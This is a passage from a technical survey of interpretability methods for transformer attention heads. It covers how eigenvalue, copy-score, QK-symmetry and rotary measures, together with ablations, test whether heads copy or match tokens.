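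The eigenvalue score fails worse on the matrix of ones. A head with this matrix adds 1 to both logits whichever token it attends to, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A head can therefore have a perfect eigenvalue score and no effect on the predictions. Subtracting each column's mean before testing removes this problem. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the mean logit for the same reason when measuring a head's contribution to a prediction.

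The matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) copies the first token even though its first diagonal entry is negative. Attending to that token lowers its logit by 1 but lowers the other token's by 3, so the first token becomes more likely. The diagonal test is too strict here. The transpose, in the next row, has the same eigenvalues, trace and diagonal, but it fails to copy the first token, because attending to that token lowers its logit by 1 and raises the other's by 2. No test that uses only eigenvalues or diagonal entries can therefore distinguish these two matrices.

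How can a matrix with only positive eigenvalues make a token less likely? The eigenvectors of the transposed matrix are (3, −2), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 2. They point in nearly opposite or nearly the same directions, depending on sign, and are far from perpendicular. The first token is (1, 0), which equals (3, −2) minus twice (1, −1). The matrix leaves (3, −2) alone and doubles (1, −1), so the subtraction overshoots:

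$$M\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}3\\-2\end{bmatrix} - 4\begin{bmatrix}1\\-1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}-1\\2\end{bmatrix}.$$

A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and if its eigenvalues are positive, none of its diagonal entries can be negative. Expanded OV matrices are generally not symmetric, so this guarantee does not generally apply to them.

Copying within a category is harder to distinguish from literal copying. Suppose the vocabulary is "he", "him", "she" and "her", and a head that attends to either masculine pronoun raises the logits of both by 1, and does the same for the feminine pronouns. Its matrix has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0, every diagonal entry is positive, and the eigenvalue score is 1. Subtracting the column means leaves a single nonzero eigenvalue of 2, so the score is still 1. But the head copies only gender, so attending to "he" raises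 "him" as much as "he".

Of these tests, only the ranking test with $k = 1$ and no ties distinguishes the pronoun head from a literal copier. With $k = 2$, the pronoun head passes for every token. A larger $k$ is useful because it lets a head pass when it raises "Mary" both with and without a leading space, but it also passes a head that raises a token's whole category, if that category has no more than $k$ members.

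A head can pass the ranking test by making each token raise its own score the most, even though its table $M$ can't match the identity matrix. An identity matrix for 50,000 tokens has rank 50,000, and a head's table has rank at most 64. One table that passes assigns each token $a$ its own unit vector $u_a$ with 64 numbers and sets $M_{ab} = u_a^\top u_b$. Each token then raises its own score by 1 and every other token's score by less than 1. If the vectors are random, the next-highest of the 50,000 tokens gains about 0.5. The same construction works with vectors of only two numbers, spaced evenly around a circle, but the next-highest token is then less than one part in 100 million behind. So passing the ranking test means little unless the margin is also reported.

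### The evidence from one-layer models

Elhage and colleagues plotted the eigenvalue scores of the 12 heads in a one-layer model and concluded that 10 were "significantly copying". The largest entries in the expanded matrices supported this conclusion, as did the diagonal entries, which were mostly positive. Olsson and colleagues later found that, in small attention-only models, the eigenvalue score correlated well with the behavioural copying score, which is measured while the model runs.

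For their null baseline, Elhage and colleagues used Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers. The eigenvalue score of such a matrix is zero on average, and the size of chance variation is easy to estimate. If an $n$-by-$n$ Ginibre matrix has entries of variance 1, its trace has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$, and its eigenvalues have an average size of about $\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{n}$. The score therefore has a standard deviation of about

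$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{n \cdot \tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1.5}{n},$$

or 0.02 for a 64-by-64 matrix. By this standard even a score of 0.1 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so beating a random matrix is a low bar.

The threshold may be wrong for other models, because the eigenvalues also depend on $W_E W_U$, which is trained. If a single direction dominated that product, the 64-by-64 matrix would have one large eigenvalue and many small ones, and even a head with random weights would score close to 1 or −1, each about half the time. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide residual streams, the embeddings and unembeddings are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. A better baseline would keep the trained $W_E$ and $W_U$ and randomise only the head.

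"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not proof, because eigenvectors need not be perpendicular and some tokens can lower their own logits. It also reports that some heads in slightly larger models than the ones it analyzes copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms, without copying individual tokens. The finding that 10 of 12 heads copy is therefore well supported if "copy" includes raising the logits of similar tokens, but the scores alone do not show how many of the 10 rank the attended token first.

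Adhikari applied the score in 2025 to the one-layer models trained on the three-name task, which suit it well because they have no MLPs or normalisation. A model with a single head learned an OV matrix that copied correctly, with each name raising its own logit and slightly lowering the others. But the model still could not do the task, because the head attended about equally to both names and so gave each a probability of about 0.5.

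In the two-head model that solved the task, all of one head's OV eigenvalues indicated copying. Half of the other head's eigenvalues were positive, and the rest were complex with negative real parts. Adhikari interprets this as copying one name while subtracting the other. The heads' measured outputs fit that interpretation, since one pointed mostly along the sum of the two name directions and the other mostly along the correct name's direction minus the incorrect name's. But the eigenvalues can't establish it, because the OV matrix treats a name the same way whether it is the correct or incorrect one in a given text. To favour the correct name, the head also has to attend to the two names by different amounts.

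### Why the test weakens in larger models

In larger models, most heads do not read the plain embeddings that the expanded OV matrix assumes, so the eigenvalue score can be too low or too high. Suppose the first MLP turns the vector for "cat" into the vector for "dog" and vice versa, and a later head's OV matrix swaps them back. The head copies both tokens, but the expanded matrix is computed from the original embeddings and swaps them, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1 and its score is 0. If the later head's OV matrix were the identity instead, the head would score 1 while turning every "cat" into "dog".

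The eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ alone, without the embeddings, don't reliably show whether a head copies, because a head can read and write in different directions. The toy induction head read the first block of the stream and wrote to the third. Its expanded matrix was four times the identity, a perfect copier, but every eigenvalue of its $W_{OV}$ was zero. An eigenvalue compares an output with an input, so it measures copying only if both use the same directions to represent the same token.

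Olsson and colleagues wrote that eigenvalue analysis is much more complicated in large models with MLPs. They still described positive eigenvalues as the easiest way to characterise copying matrices, but for models of up to 13 billion parameters they defined induction heads by how the heads behave on repeated random tokens.

### The name-mover test

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, kept the weight matrices and changed the input. (Their first author, Kevin Wang, is not the Wang who built the communication map.) They were tracing how GPT-2 Small solves the full-sentence version of the name task. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink, the name to predict is "Mary". Three heads in layers 9 and 10 attended to the correct name and raised its logit. They called these name mover heads, and tested whether they copy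 names in general:

1. Run the model on a sentence and take the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix, which gives the head's output if it put all its attention on that name.
3. Apply the final layer normalisation and the unembedding to get logits.
4. Check whether the name is among the five highest.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. (Two other heads scored 98% with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, which means that they suppress the names they attend to.)

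A random ranking would place the name in the top five of about 50,000 tokens 0.01% of the time. The comparison with other trained heads is more informative because it shows that the name movers are unusual even among trained heads. The result also rules out the simplest kind of category copying, in which a head raises names in general and ranks them the same way whichever name it reads. The sentences used 100 first names, and such a head could put only five of them in the top five, so it would score about 5%. The test doesn't require the name to rank first, and because it covers only names, it can't show that these heads would copy verbs or numbers.

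In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with new software and found the names in the top five in 96% to 100% of cases. They caution that this shows a tendency to copy, not that a head copied the answer when the model originally ran. When they replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the gap between the correct and incorrect names' logits rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, so a head can have a nearly perfect copy score even if the model performs as well without it. Wang and colleagues had found that the gap fell by only 5%, and traced this to other heads that take over when the name movers are missing.

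Using the stream after the first MLP is also only a partial correction, since a head in layer 9 reads the output of eight more layers. It may be adequate for names in GPT-2 Small, but it is less likely to be adequate in a larger model such as DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined the Chinchilla heads that attend to the letter of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question and raise that letter's logit. It multiplied the outputs of earlier MLPs and heads at the letters' positions by each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. Almost all the significant contributions came from MLPs, mostly after layer 15, and different heads relied on different MLPs. A test that stopped after the first MLP would therefore miss most of what these heads copy from, and no single set of corrected embeddings would work for all of them.

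The procedure itself is easy to adapt to other outputs. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) used it to check whether a head that reads a number puts the next number in its top five. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) generalises this to any relation $R$ that can be written as a set $D_R$ of token pairs, such as countries and their capitals. In the present notation, with source tokens in the columns, the score is

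$$\frac{1}{|D_R|}\,\Big|\{(s,t) \in D_R : t \in \text{top}_k(M_{\cdot s})\}\Big| ,$$

the share of pairs for which attending to $s$ puts $t$ in the top $k$. Literal copying is the relation that pairs every token with itself.

This suggests that we can detect copying within a category by scoring a head on pairs such as ("he", "him") as well as ("he", "he"). A literal copier scores high only when the two tokens are the same, while the pronoun head scores equally high on both pairs. The choice of input matters too, because using these pairs doesn't correct for any re-encoding of the residual stream by earlier layers.

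### Closure under repetition

Some heads have an OV matrix that does nearly the same thing when applied twice as when applied once, apart from a change of scale:

$$W_{OV}^2 \approx \alpha\,W_{OV} .$$

This may sound like copying, since copying a copy changes nothing. Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, measured how often it occurs. Writing $T$ for $W_{OV}$, they score each head by

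$$P(T) = \frac{\langle T^2, T\rangle^2}{\|T^2\|_F^2\,\|T\|_F^2} ,$$

where $\langle T^2, T\rangle$ multiplies corresponding entries and adds them up. The score is 1 if $T^2$ is an exact multiple of $T$. Across six models with 2.8 billion to 235 billion parameters, between 4% and 8% of heads scored at least 0.9.

A comparison of two 64-by-64 matrices shows why this is a different property. If $W_O$ and $W_V$ both have full rank, $W_{OV}^2 = \alpha W_{OV}$ holds exactly when

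$$W_V W_O = \alpha I .$$

The eigenvalue test for copying uses $W_V (W_E W_U) W_O$ instead. Closure depends on whether a head could read back its own output, not on the embedding or unembedding.

Neither property implies the other. The toy induction head copies every token, but it writes to a block that it doesn't read, so its $W_{OV}^2$ is zero. The 2×2 matrix of ones satisfies $M^2 = 2M$ but doesn't favor the attended token. The negative identity matrix is also closed, with $\alpha = -1$.

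Closure can, however, produce an extreme eigenvalue score. If $T^2 = \alpha T$ and $Tv = \lambda v$, then $\lambda^2 = \alpha\lambda$, so every eigenvalue is either 0 or $\alpha$. The eigenvalue score of a closed head, calculated on $W_{OV}$ without the embeddings, is therefore exactly 1 or −1, whether or not the head copies any tokens. Feng and Li found that $\alpha$ was negative in 69% to 76% of the high-scoring heads in the three largest models, which have 13 billion parameters or more. Those heads would reverse their own output if they read it back, which is the opposite of copying.

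The pattern is clearly a product of training. When Feng and Li paired each head's $W_O$ with the $W_V$ of another head in the same layer, no head reached 0.9, and the median score fell to about 0.0001. In a separate set of nine models, they kept each head's singular values and the subspaces it reads from and writes to, but scrambled which input directions map to which output directions. The median score fell from 0.34 to 0.0001, so low rank and overlapping subspaces don't explain it either. (A matrix of rank 1 is an exception, since it is always closed unless its square is zero.)

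The role of closure in a model is unknown. A head never applies its OV matrix to its own output, because it reads the stream before it writes and its output goes only to later layers. Feng and Li describe their results as structural, with no evidence yet that predictions depend on closure.

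## When a query-key matrix counts as matching

In the sequence A B C A, a previous-token head stores a copy of the first A at B's position. At the second A, an induction head uses that copy to find B's position. This requires a "same token" test, a score that is high when the current token equals the preceding token stored at a position.

### The composed matrix

The induction circuit's table $W$, built from both heads' weights, provides this test:

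$$W = W_E^\top W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E .$$

The rows are current tokens and the columns are stored predecessors. For literal matching, the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal. The comparison is within rows because the softmax compares the sources available to one destination. Adding 3 to a whole row doesn't change the attention weights, but adding 3 to the "dog" column makes the head attend more to positions after "dog", whatever the current token is.

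Eigenvalues are meaningful for the scoring matrix $W$ because its rows and columns list the same vocabulary. If $Wv = \lambda v$ for a real combination of tokens $v$, then $v^\top W v = \lambda \|v\|^2$, so a positive $\lambda$ means the combination scores positively against itself. The eigenvalues also add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is the total score for same-token pairs.

A head can still get a high eigenvalue score without matching tokens. If a table's rows for "cat" and "dog" are both (1, 3), its eigenvalues are 4 and 0, so it scores a perfect 1, yet the head attends more to positions after "dog" in both cases. Subtracting each row's mean leaves a table with two rows of (−1, 1), whose eigenvalues are both zero.

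The product must include the previous-token head's OV matrix. In the nine-number toy circuit, $W_{QK}$ compares the first block at the destination with the second block at the source, so all of its eigenvalues are zero, while $W$ is five times the identity.

### The 2021 check

Elhage and colleagues computed eigenvalue scores for this composed matrix and for the OV matrix, and plotted the heads of their two-layer model by these two scores. All the induction heads were in the corner where both scores are most positive.

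*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* raises the objection that this might be circular, because the heads were first noticed for their high K-composition and $W$ contains the same product of matrices. It replies that large K-composition doesn't have to be positive, and that nothing in the selection favoured positive OV matrices either. This is right, because replacing $W_{QK}$ with $-W_{QK}$ leaves the composition score unchanged but turns an eigenvalue score of 1 into −1. The number that the paper's faulty library computed was also a norm, so it didn't depend on sign either.

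Another gap in the check is that $W$ includes what the earlier head writes but not where it attends. If that head attended to its own position, $W$ would be the same, but the later head would look for earlier copies of the current token instead of the tokens after them. Settling this requires attention patterns, which Elhage and colleagues also measured on repeated random tokens.

Researchers have found the same kind of match between features in larger models. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* traced an induction head on a text in which "WebM" occurs twice. The head attended from the second "Web" to the first "M" because a "Web" feature matched a feature for "the preceding token is Web". Most of the preceding-token feature's contribution came through what is likely a previous-token head.

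A QK matrix can match tokens that are not identical. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". The QK matrix matched a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV matrix then copied the line break, as in ordinary induction, so only the QK match was inexact. A diagonal test on tokens would miss this match.

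A QK matrix can also avoid matches. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in one country when one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, one head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. The country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities were positively aligned (0.17), so the head's weights had reversed the sign. The head's behaviour on ordinary text was much harder to summarise.

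### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

The composed test requires knowing which earlier head to include. A cheaper approach is to look at $M = W_{QK}$ alone. Any square matrix splits into two parts,

$$M_S = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^\top), \qquad M_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^\top).$$

The symmetric part of a query-key matrix gives two vectors the same score whichever is the destination, so it can express similarity. The antisymmetric part gives a score that changes sign when the vectors swap roles, so every vector scores zero against itself. This part can express direction, such as "in" attending back to "keep" without "keep" attending back to "in". *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (Jamil and Kapadia, 2026) calls the symmetric part filtering and the antisymmetric part routing.

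A QK matrix can match tokens without being symmetric. The toy circuit's matrix is not symmetric, yet its score is 5 times the match between the current token and the source's predecessor. The table shows what happens in A B C A if the induction head keeps only one part of its QK matrix.

| Part kept | Score for B | Score for C | Attention to B | Attention to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 5 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.007 |
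| symmetric | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| antisymmetric | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0.85 | 0.006 |

The symmetric part also makes the comparison in reverse, matching the destination's predecessor, C, with the token at each source. It doesn't distinguish a source that comes after a copy of the current token from a source that is a copy of the previous token, but the antisymmetric part does.

### Why random matrices look directional

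The squared Frobenius norms of the two parts add up to that of $M$. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, uses the identity

$$\frac{\|M_S\|_F^2}{\|M\|_F^2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{tr}(M^2)}{2\|M\|_F^2}$$

to find what to expect from random weights. The trace of $M^2$ adds up the products $M_{ab}M_{ba}$. In a random matrix, these average to zero except on the diagonal, which leaves an expected symmetric fraction of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2N}$ for a stream of width $N$. The head's own dimension doesn't matter. The antisymmetric share, $\|M_A\|_F / \|M\|_F$, is therefore about $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707.

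An antisymmetric share is easy to misread without the chance value, which is about 0.707 for a large random matrix. A head with a share of 0.6 is more symmetric than chance, although 0.6 may sound strongly directional. The toy induction head's share is exactly 0.707, so this measure can't distinguish a perfect matching circuit from noise.

O'Desky measured 9,512 trained heads in fourteen models and found that 76% to 99% of each model's heads were more symmetric than the random baseline. Jamil and Kapadia split attention scores on real text into symmetric and antisymmetric parts, and found that the antisymmetric part was larger in only 48 of GPT-2 Large's 720 heads. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) found more symmetry in models that fill in missing words using text on both sides than in models that predict the next token. They argue that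 two-sided training uses every token both as context and as a target, so its weight updates are nearly symmetric.

Counting the signs of the symmetric part's eigenvalues tells us nothing at all. For any vector $x$,

$$x^\top M x = (W_Q x)^\top (W_K x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\|(W_Q + W_K)x\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\|(W_Q - W_K)x\|^2 .$$

O'Desky proves that if the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are linearly independent, the symmetric part of $W$ has exactly 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues for queries and keys of 64 numbers each. Every head measured fits this. Migliarini had earlier found that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues of a GPT-2 head were negative, and linked the negative eigenvalues to self-suppression, but the theorem would lead us to expect roughly half to be negative. The sizes of the eigenvalues can still be informative. The 2021 check avoids the problem because it uses the eigenvalues of $W$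 itself, which can all be positive.

### Spectral signatures of head types

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Hengyu Li, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether these properties reveal what a head does. Li correlated measures of $W_{QK}$ with scores for different behaviours in GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. Duplicate-token heads attend to earlier copies of the current token.

| Measure of $W_{QK}$ | Previous-token | Duplicate-token | Induction | Copying by the OV matrix |
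|---|---|---|---|---|
| antisymmetric share | 0.47 | −0.59 | −0.50 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| positive eigenvalues' share of total size | −0.63 | 0.59 | 0.57 | not significant |

Li preregistered the prediction that induction heads would be directional, but they lean symmetric, like duplicate-token heads. Li's explanation, written before computing the correlations, is that the previous-token head already handles the direction, so the induction head only has to compare content. But the toy circuit also relies on a previous-token head, and its induction head is no more symmetric than chance. Symmetry also requires the stored predecessor to occupy directions similar to those of a current token. The correlation suggests that this is partly true in GPT-2.

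Li then removed one part of $W_{QK}$ at a time from each head. The resulting increases in loss on ordinary text, summed over all heads, were 2.60 for the symmetric part and 0.39 for the antisymmetric part. Removing the antisymmetric part from any single head raised the loss by at most 0.02. On repeated sequences, however, removing it from the induction head L5H1 raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77, and removing it from the previous-token head L4H11 raised the loss by about half. Two other well-known induction heads were barely affected. None of the spectral measures predicted which heads would need their antisymmetric part, so a head can belong to a class that leans symmetric and still depend on its antisymmetric part.

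#### Previous-token heads and position

Li also measured how rotational each QK matrix is:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i |\text{Im}\,\lambda_i|}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|} .$$

$D$ is 0 if all the eigenvalues are real, and 0.58 for the ring in which each of three tokens raises the next. It averages 0.61 for random matrices with the same singular values as GPT-2's heads. The table shows where each model's five strongest previous-token heads rank on $D$ among all its heads, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

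| Model | How it encodes position | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | learned vectors | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned vectors | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned vectors | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | penalty on distant tokens | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410M | rotary, 25% of dimensions | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | rotary, 25% of dimensions | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | rotary, all dimensions | 0.79 |

All three rotary models rank above the other four. There are 35 ways to choose three models out of seven, so the probability of this happening by chance is 1/35, or $p = 0.029$, the lowest value possible with seven models. The separation also holds for the single strongest head and for the top three or ten. This fits how the models handle position. With learned position vectors, a head can find the previous token by matching neighbouring vectors, and the causal mask rules out the next token. BLOOM's penalty acts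 outside the QK matrix, while rotary heads have to use rotations.

The seven models provide less evidence than seven unrelated models would, because two of the three rotary models are from the same family. Li also focused on the strongest heads because correlations across all heads were inconsistent among the learned-position models, so the result needs repeating on new models.

An experiment on the rotary models supports the mechanism. Li removed the part of a head's score that distinguishes looking back a given distance from looking forward by the same distance. In each model, the head where this removal damaged induction most was one of the two strongest previous-token heads. In Pythia-410M, the loss on repeated sequences rose from 0.52 to 2.24.

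The word "signature" could mislead, though, because the previous-token heads in rotary models have values of $D$ close to those of random matrices. Li followed two Pythia models through 22 checkpoints each, and every head started at the random value of about 0.61. The weights of the future previous-token head began to stand out on a related measure of rotation only as its behaviour appeared, not before. The previous-token heads stand out on $D$ mainly because they kept their values over the next hundredfold increase in training, while the median head's fell to between 0.40 and 0.45.

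#### Training with parts forbidden

To test whether any of this structure is necessary, Li trained two-layer attention-only models from scratch with a penalty on one part of the QK matrix. In each training sequence, a new random rule determined which token usually followed which, so the models had to learn induction. Li did five runs per condition.

| Positions | Penalised part | Time to learn induction |
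|---|---|---|
| absolute | none | 600 steps |
| absolute | antisymmetric part | 2.9 times as long |
| rotary | none | 940 steps |
| rotary | antisymmetric part | 1.7 times as long |
| rotary | part that tells back from forward | 1.4 times as long |

Every model learned the task fully, so none of these parts is necessary, at least in models this small, but each restriction slowed learning significantly. Li had expected suppressing the rotary part to do more harm, and was most surprised that symmetry slowed learning so much with absolute positions. Those models found an antisymmetric solution most quickly, even though the strongest previous-token heads in large models with learned positions look symmetric. Li attributes the difference to the large models' roughly thousandfold longer training, but the experiment doesn't test this.

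The rotary models with a symmetric $W_{QK}$ still attended to the previous token. They can do this because the score uses $W_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_K$. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both the identity, their product is symmetric even though the rotation between them is not. Testing only $W_Q^\top W_K$ in a rotary model can therefore miss the part of the score that provides direction.

### The ρ measure

Bento's measure $\rho$ takes the size of a rotary head's positional part relative to its fixed part, and averages it over a range of distances:

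$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\|W_Q^\top (R(\Delta) - I) W_K\|_F^2}{\|W_Q^\top W_K\|_F^2}, \qquad \mathcal{D} = \{1, 2, 4, 8, \dots\},$$

with distances up to the context length. Suppose a head has a single coordinate pair and both its matrices are the identity. Each term is then $2 - 2\cos(\theta\Delta)$, where $\theta$ is the rotation per position. Over distances 1, 2 and 4, a pair that turns 60 degrees per position gives a $\rho$ of 2.33, and one that turns 1 degree gives 0.002. If $\rho$ is exactly zero, distance has no effect on the head's scores at any of the sampled distances, whatever the text.

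Induction heads should have a low $\rho$, because a match counts equally however far back it is. In all four of Bento's models, they do:

| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads are all within |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

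An older paper, *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023), reported similar evidence. It split attention scores into position and content terms and found that the position terms explained attention to neighbouring tokens, while the content terms explained attention to identical tokens and to tokens about to be copied.

A low $\rho$ means that distance has little influence on a head's scores, but it doesn't determine which content the head matches, so it isn't enough to make an induction head. A duplicate-token head, or one that attends to any name, could have an equally low value. Induction also requires an earlier head to store the predecessors, and $\rho$ measures one head at a time. In Mistral-7B, which has 1,024 heads, keeping the 30% with the lowest $\rho$ leaves about 300 candidates for the ten strongest induction heads. Correlations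 in four models can't establish Bento's claim that low $\rho$ is necessary for induction, but they do support using $\rho$ to narrow the search in rotary models, which takes little compute.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

None of these measures involves the head's own OV matrix. Reversing the sign of an induction head's $W_{OV}$ does not change $W$, the antisymmetric share, $D$, $\rho$, or the head's attention pattern on any given input, but the head then lowers the logit of the token it used to copy. Li's near-zero correlation between the antisymmetric share and copying suggests that matching and copying also vary separately in practice, at least in GPT-2 Small. A head that passes every matching test could therefore be copying the token it attends to, suppressing it, or writing something else.

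## Tests on running models: scores, ablations and interventions

Running the model shows what a head writes as well as where it attends. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviors on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The first is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. The second is copying, in which the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

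Several of the same researchers had earlier used the name "induction head" loosely, for behaviours and mechanisms that occurred together in small models. They needed an exact definition for models too large to analyse through their weights. The behavioural definition doesn't require a previous-token head, so different mechanisms can satisfy it. For instance, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 has induction heads that use position arithmetic.

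Random tokens rule out heads that pick the right token because it fits the context. In ordinary text, a head that attends to any surname after a first name will often attend to "Obama" after "Barack", even if it hasn't matched the earlier "Barack". Random text has no such clues, but it doesn't rule out heads that attend a fixed distance back. If a sequence of 25 tokens repeats, the right token is always 24 positions back, so a head that always attends there would pass unless the test varied the sequence length.

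### The two scores

The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention to the right token. For $N$ random tokens followed by an exact repeat, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, average it over every token of the repeat except the last:

$$\frac{A_{N+1,\,2} + A_{N+2,\,3} + \cdots + A_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1} .$$

In A B C A B C, $N$ is 3, and the score averages the attention from the second A to the first B and from the second B to the first C. Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens in four copies, after a start token, and average over ten such sequences. (Their definition at one point describes the target as a token "followed by" the current one, which would be the token before the match. The formula has the right position.)

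For the copying score, Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens without a repeat. They convert the head's output into logits, subtract the mean, and set the negative values to zero. If $\ell_k$ is the result for token $k$ before the negative values are dropped, and $a$ is the attended token, the core of the score is the ratio

$$\frac{\max(0, \ell_a)}{\sum_k \max(0, \ell_k)} ,$$

where $k$ runs over the tokens in the sample. They rescale it so that 1 means the head raises only the attended token and −1 means it raises only others.

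Because this score drops negative values, it can't distinguish a head that suppresses the attended token from one that ignores it and raises other tokens in the sample. Also, 25 random tokens will seldom include both "he" and "him", for example, so a head that raises a token's whole category can score as well as one that copies the exact token.

In small attention-only models, the prefix-matching score agrees with the weights, as the copying score does. It correlates with the trace of the composed matrix $W$, which Olsson and colleagues compute by combining the $W$ matrices for all earlier heads, weighting each by how much the earlier head attends to the previous token on a sample text. This weighting accounts for where the earlier heads attend, whereas the 2021 check covered only what the earlier head wrote.

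### Choosing a cutoff

Both scores are continuous, so counting induction heads requires a cutoff, and researchers choose very different ones. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, counts a head if its attention to the correct token is at least 50 times what it would be if the head attended evenly to every position. That cutoff is an attention weight of about 0.2 in Xu's 256-token sequences, but it would be only 0.025 in a sequence of 2,000 tokens.

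Xu checked this cutoff by ablation, using sequences in which a random pair A B occurs once and A occurs again at the end. Ablating the heads above the cutoff produced at least 94% of the achievable drop in accuracy in three models with about a billion active parameters. However, the ideal cutoff was between 10 and 30 in Pythia 1B, which left 6 to 11 heads above it, and at least 100 in OLMo 1B, which left two. Before any ablation, the models completed only 1% to 5% of the sequences correctly, so the check on OLMo 1B depends on about 20 of 2,000 sequences.

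Cutoffs also don't transfer between studies unless the scores are on the same scale. Bajaj and colleagues report average scores across heads of 0.26 to 0.54 in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a cutoff of 0.3, the average head in three of these four families would count as an induction head. If these scores followed the formula, typical heads would put a third to a half of their attention on one position among more than a thousand. This is hard to believe when other researchers find only a handful of such heads per model, so the reported scores are probably on a different scale.

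Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, require a head to exceed the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying, rather than a fixed value. Seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed. A percentile cutoff always selects the same number of heads, here about 51 on each score, even in a model with no induction heads. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both by chance.

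Their copying score is also different because it depends on where the head attends. It compares how much the head's output on the repeated half of a random sequence affects the logit of the correct next token with how much it affects the logits of 512 random tokens that are not in the sequence. A head whose OV matrix copies perfectly scores about zero if it attends to the wrong place, so a low score doesn't rule out copying by the OV matrix.

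#### Better copying with fewer induction heads

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, use attention alone, counting every head with a prefix-matching score above 0.3. Such a count can include heads that suppress the token they find. They applied it to models with an extra component at the output, which assigns a weight $\alpha(\tau)$ to every position $\tau$ in the context, much as an attention head does. It then gives each token $v$ the total weight of the positions where $v$ occurs:

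$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau:\, x_\tau = v} \alpha(\tau) .$$

The model learns how to mix these probabilities with its ordinary prediction. In this component, attending to a token is the same as predicting it, so the component has no OV matrix to interpret and no rank limit on what it can copy.

Godey and Artzi compared copy-paste models with ordinary models, all with 1.7 billion parameters. When tested on 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads and the copy-paste models had four. Yet copy-paste models with access to the full context predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested, while the ordinary models got worse as the sequences grew. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for assigning every token equal probability.

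The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how well a model copies. Godey and Artzi conclude that the extra component takes over work that ordinary models spread across many heads. That is the natural explanation, but counting attention patterns can't confirm it. Disabling the component and measuring the loss on the repeated half would test it directly.

### Removing or replacing a head's output

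A high score describes a head's behaviour on a test text, but the model's predictions may not depend on that head. Researchers test for this dependence by changing the head's output. The four most common interventions support different conclusions.

| Intervention | What other components receive | What a change in the prediction shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | nothing from the head | the model needed some part of the head's output, perhaps only a part that never varies |
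| Mean ablation | the head's average output | the model needed the part that varies with the text |
| Activation patching | the head's output from a second text | a difference between the two texts affects the prediction through this head |
| Path patching | the output from a second text, but only for chosen later components | that difference takes this particular route |

Suppose a head adds 4 to B's logit after the text A B C A. Zero ablation removes the 4. If a researcher instead patches in the head's output from A C B A, the head adds 4 to C's logit, and the prediction may switch from B to C. This switch is better evidence that the head carries the answer than the drop in B's logit under ablation, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce it.

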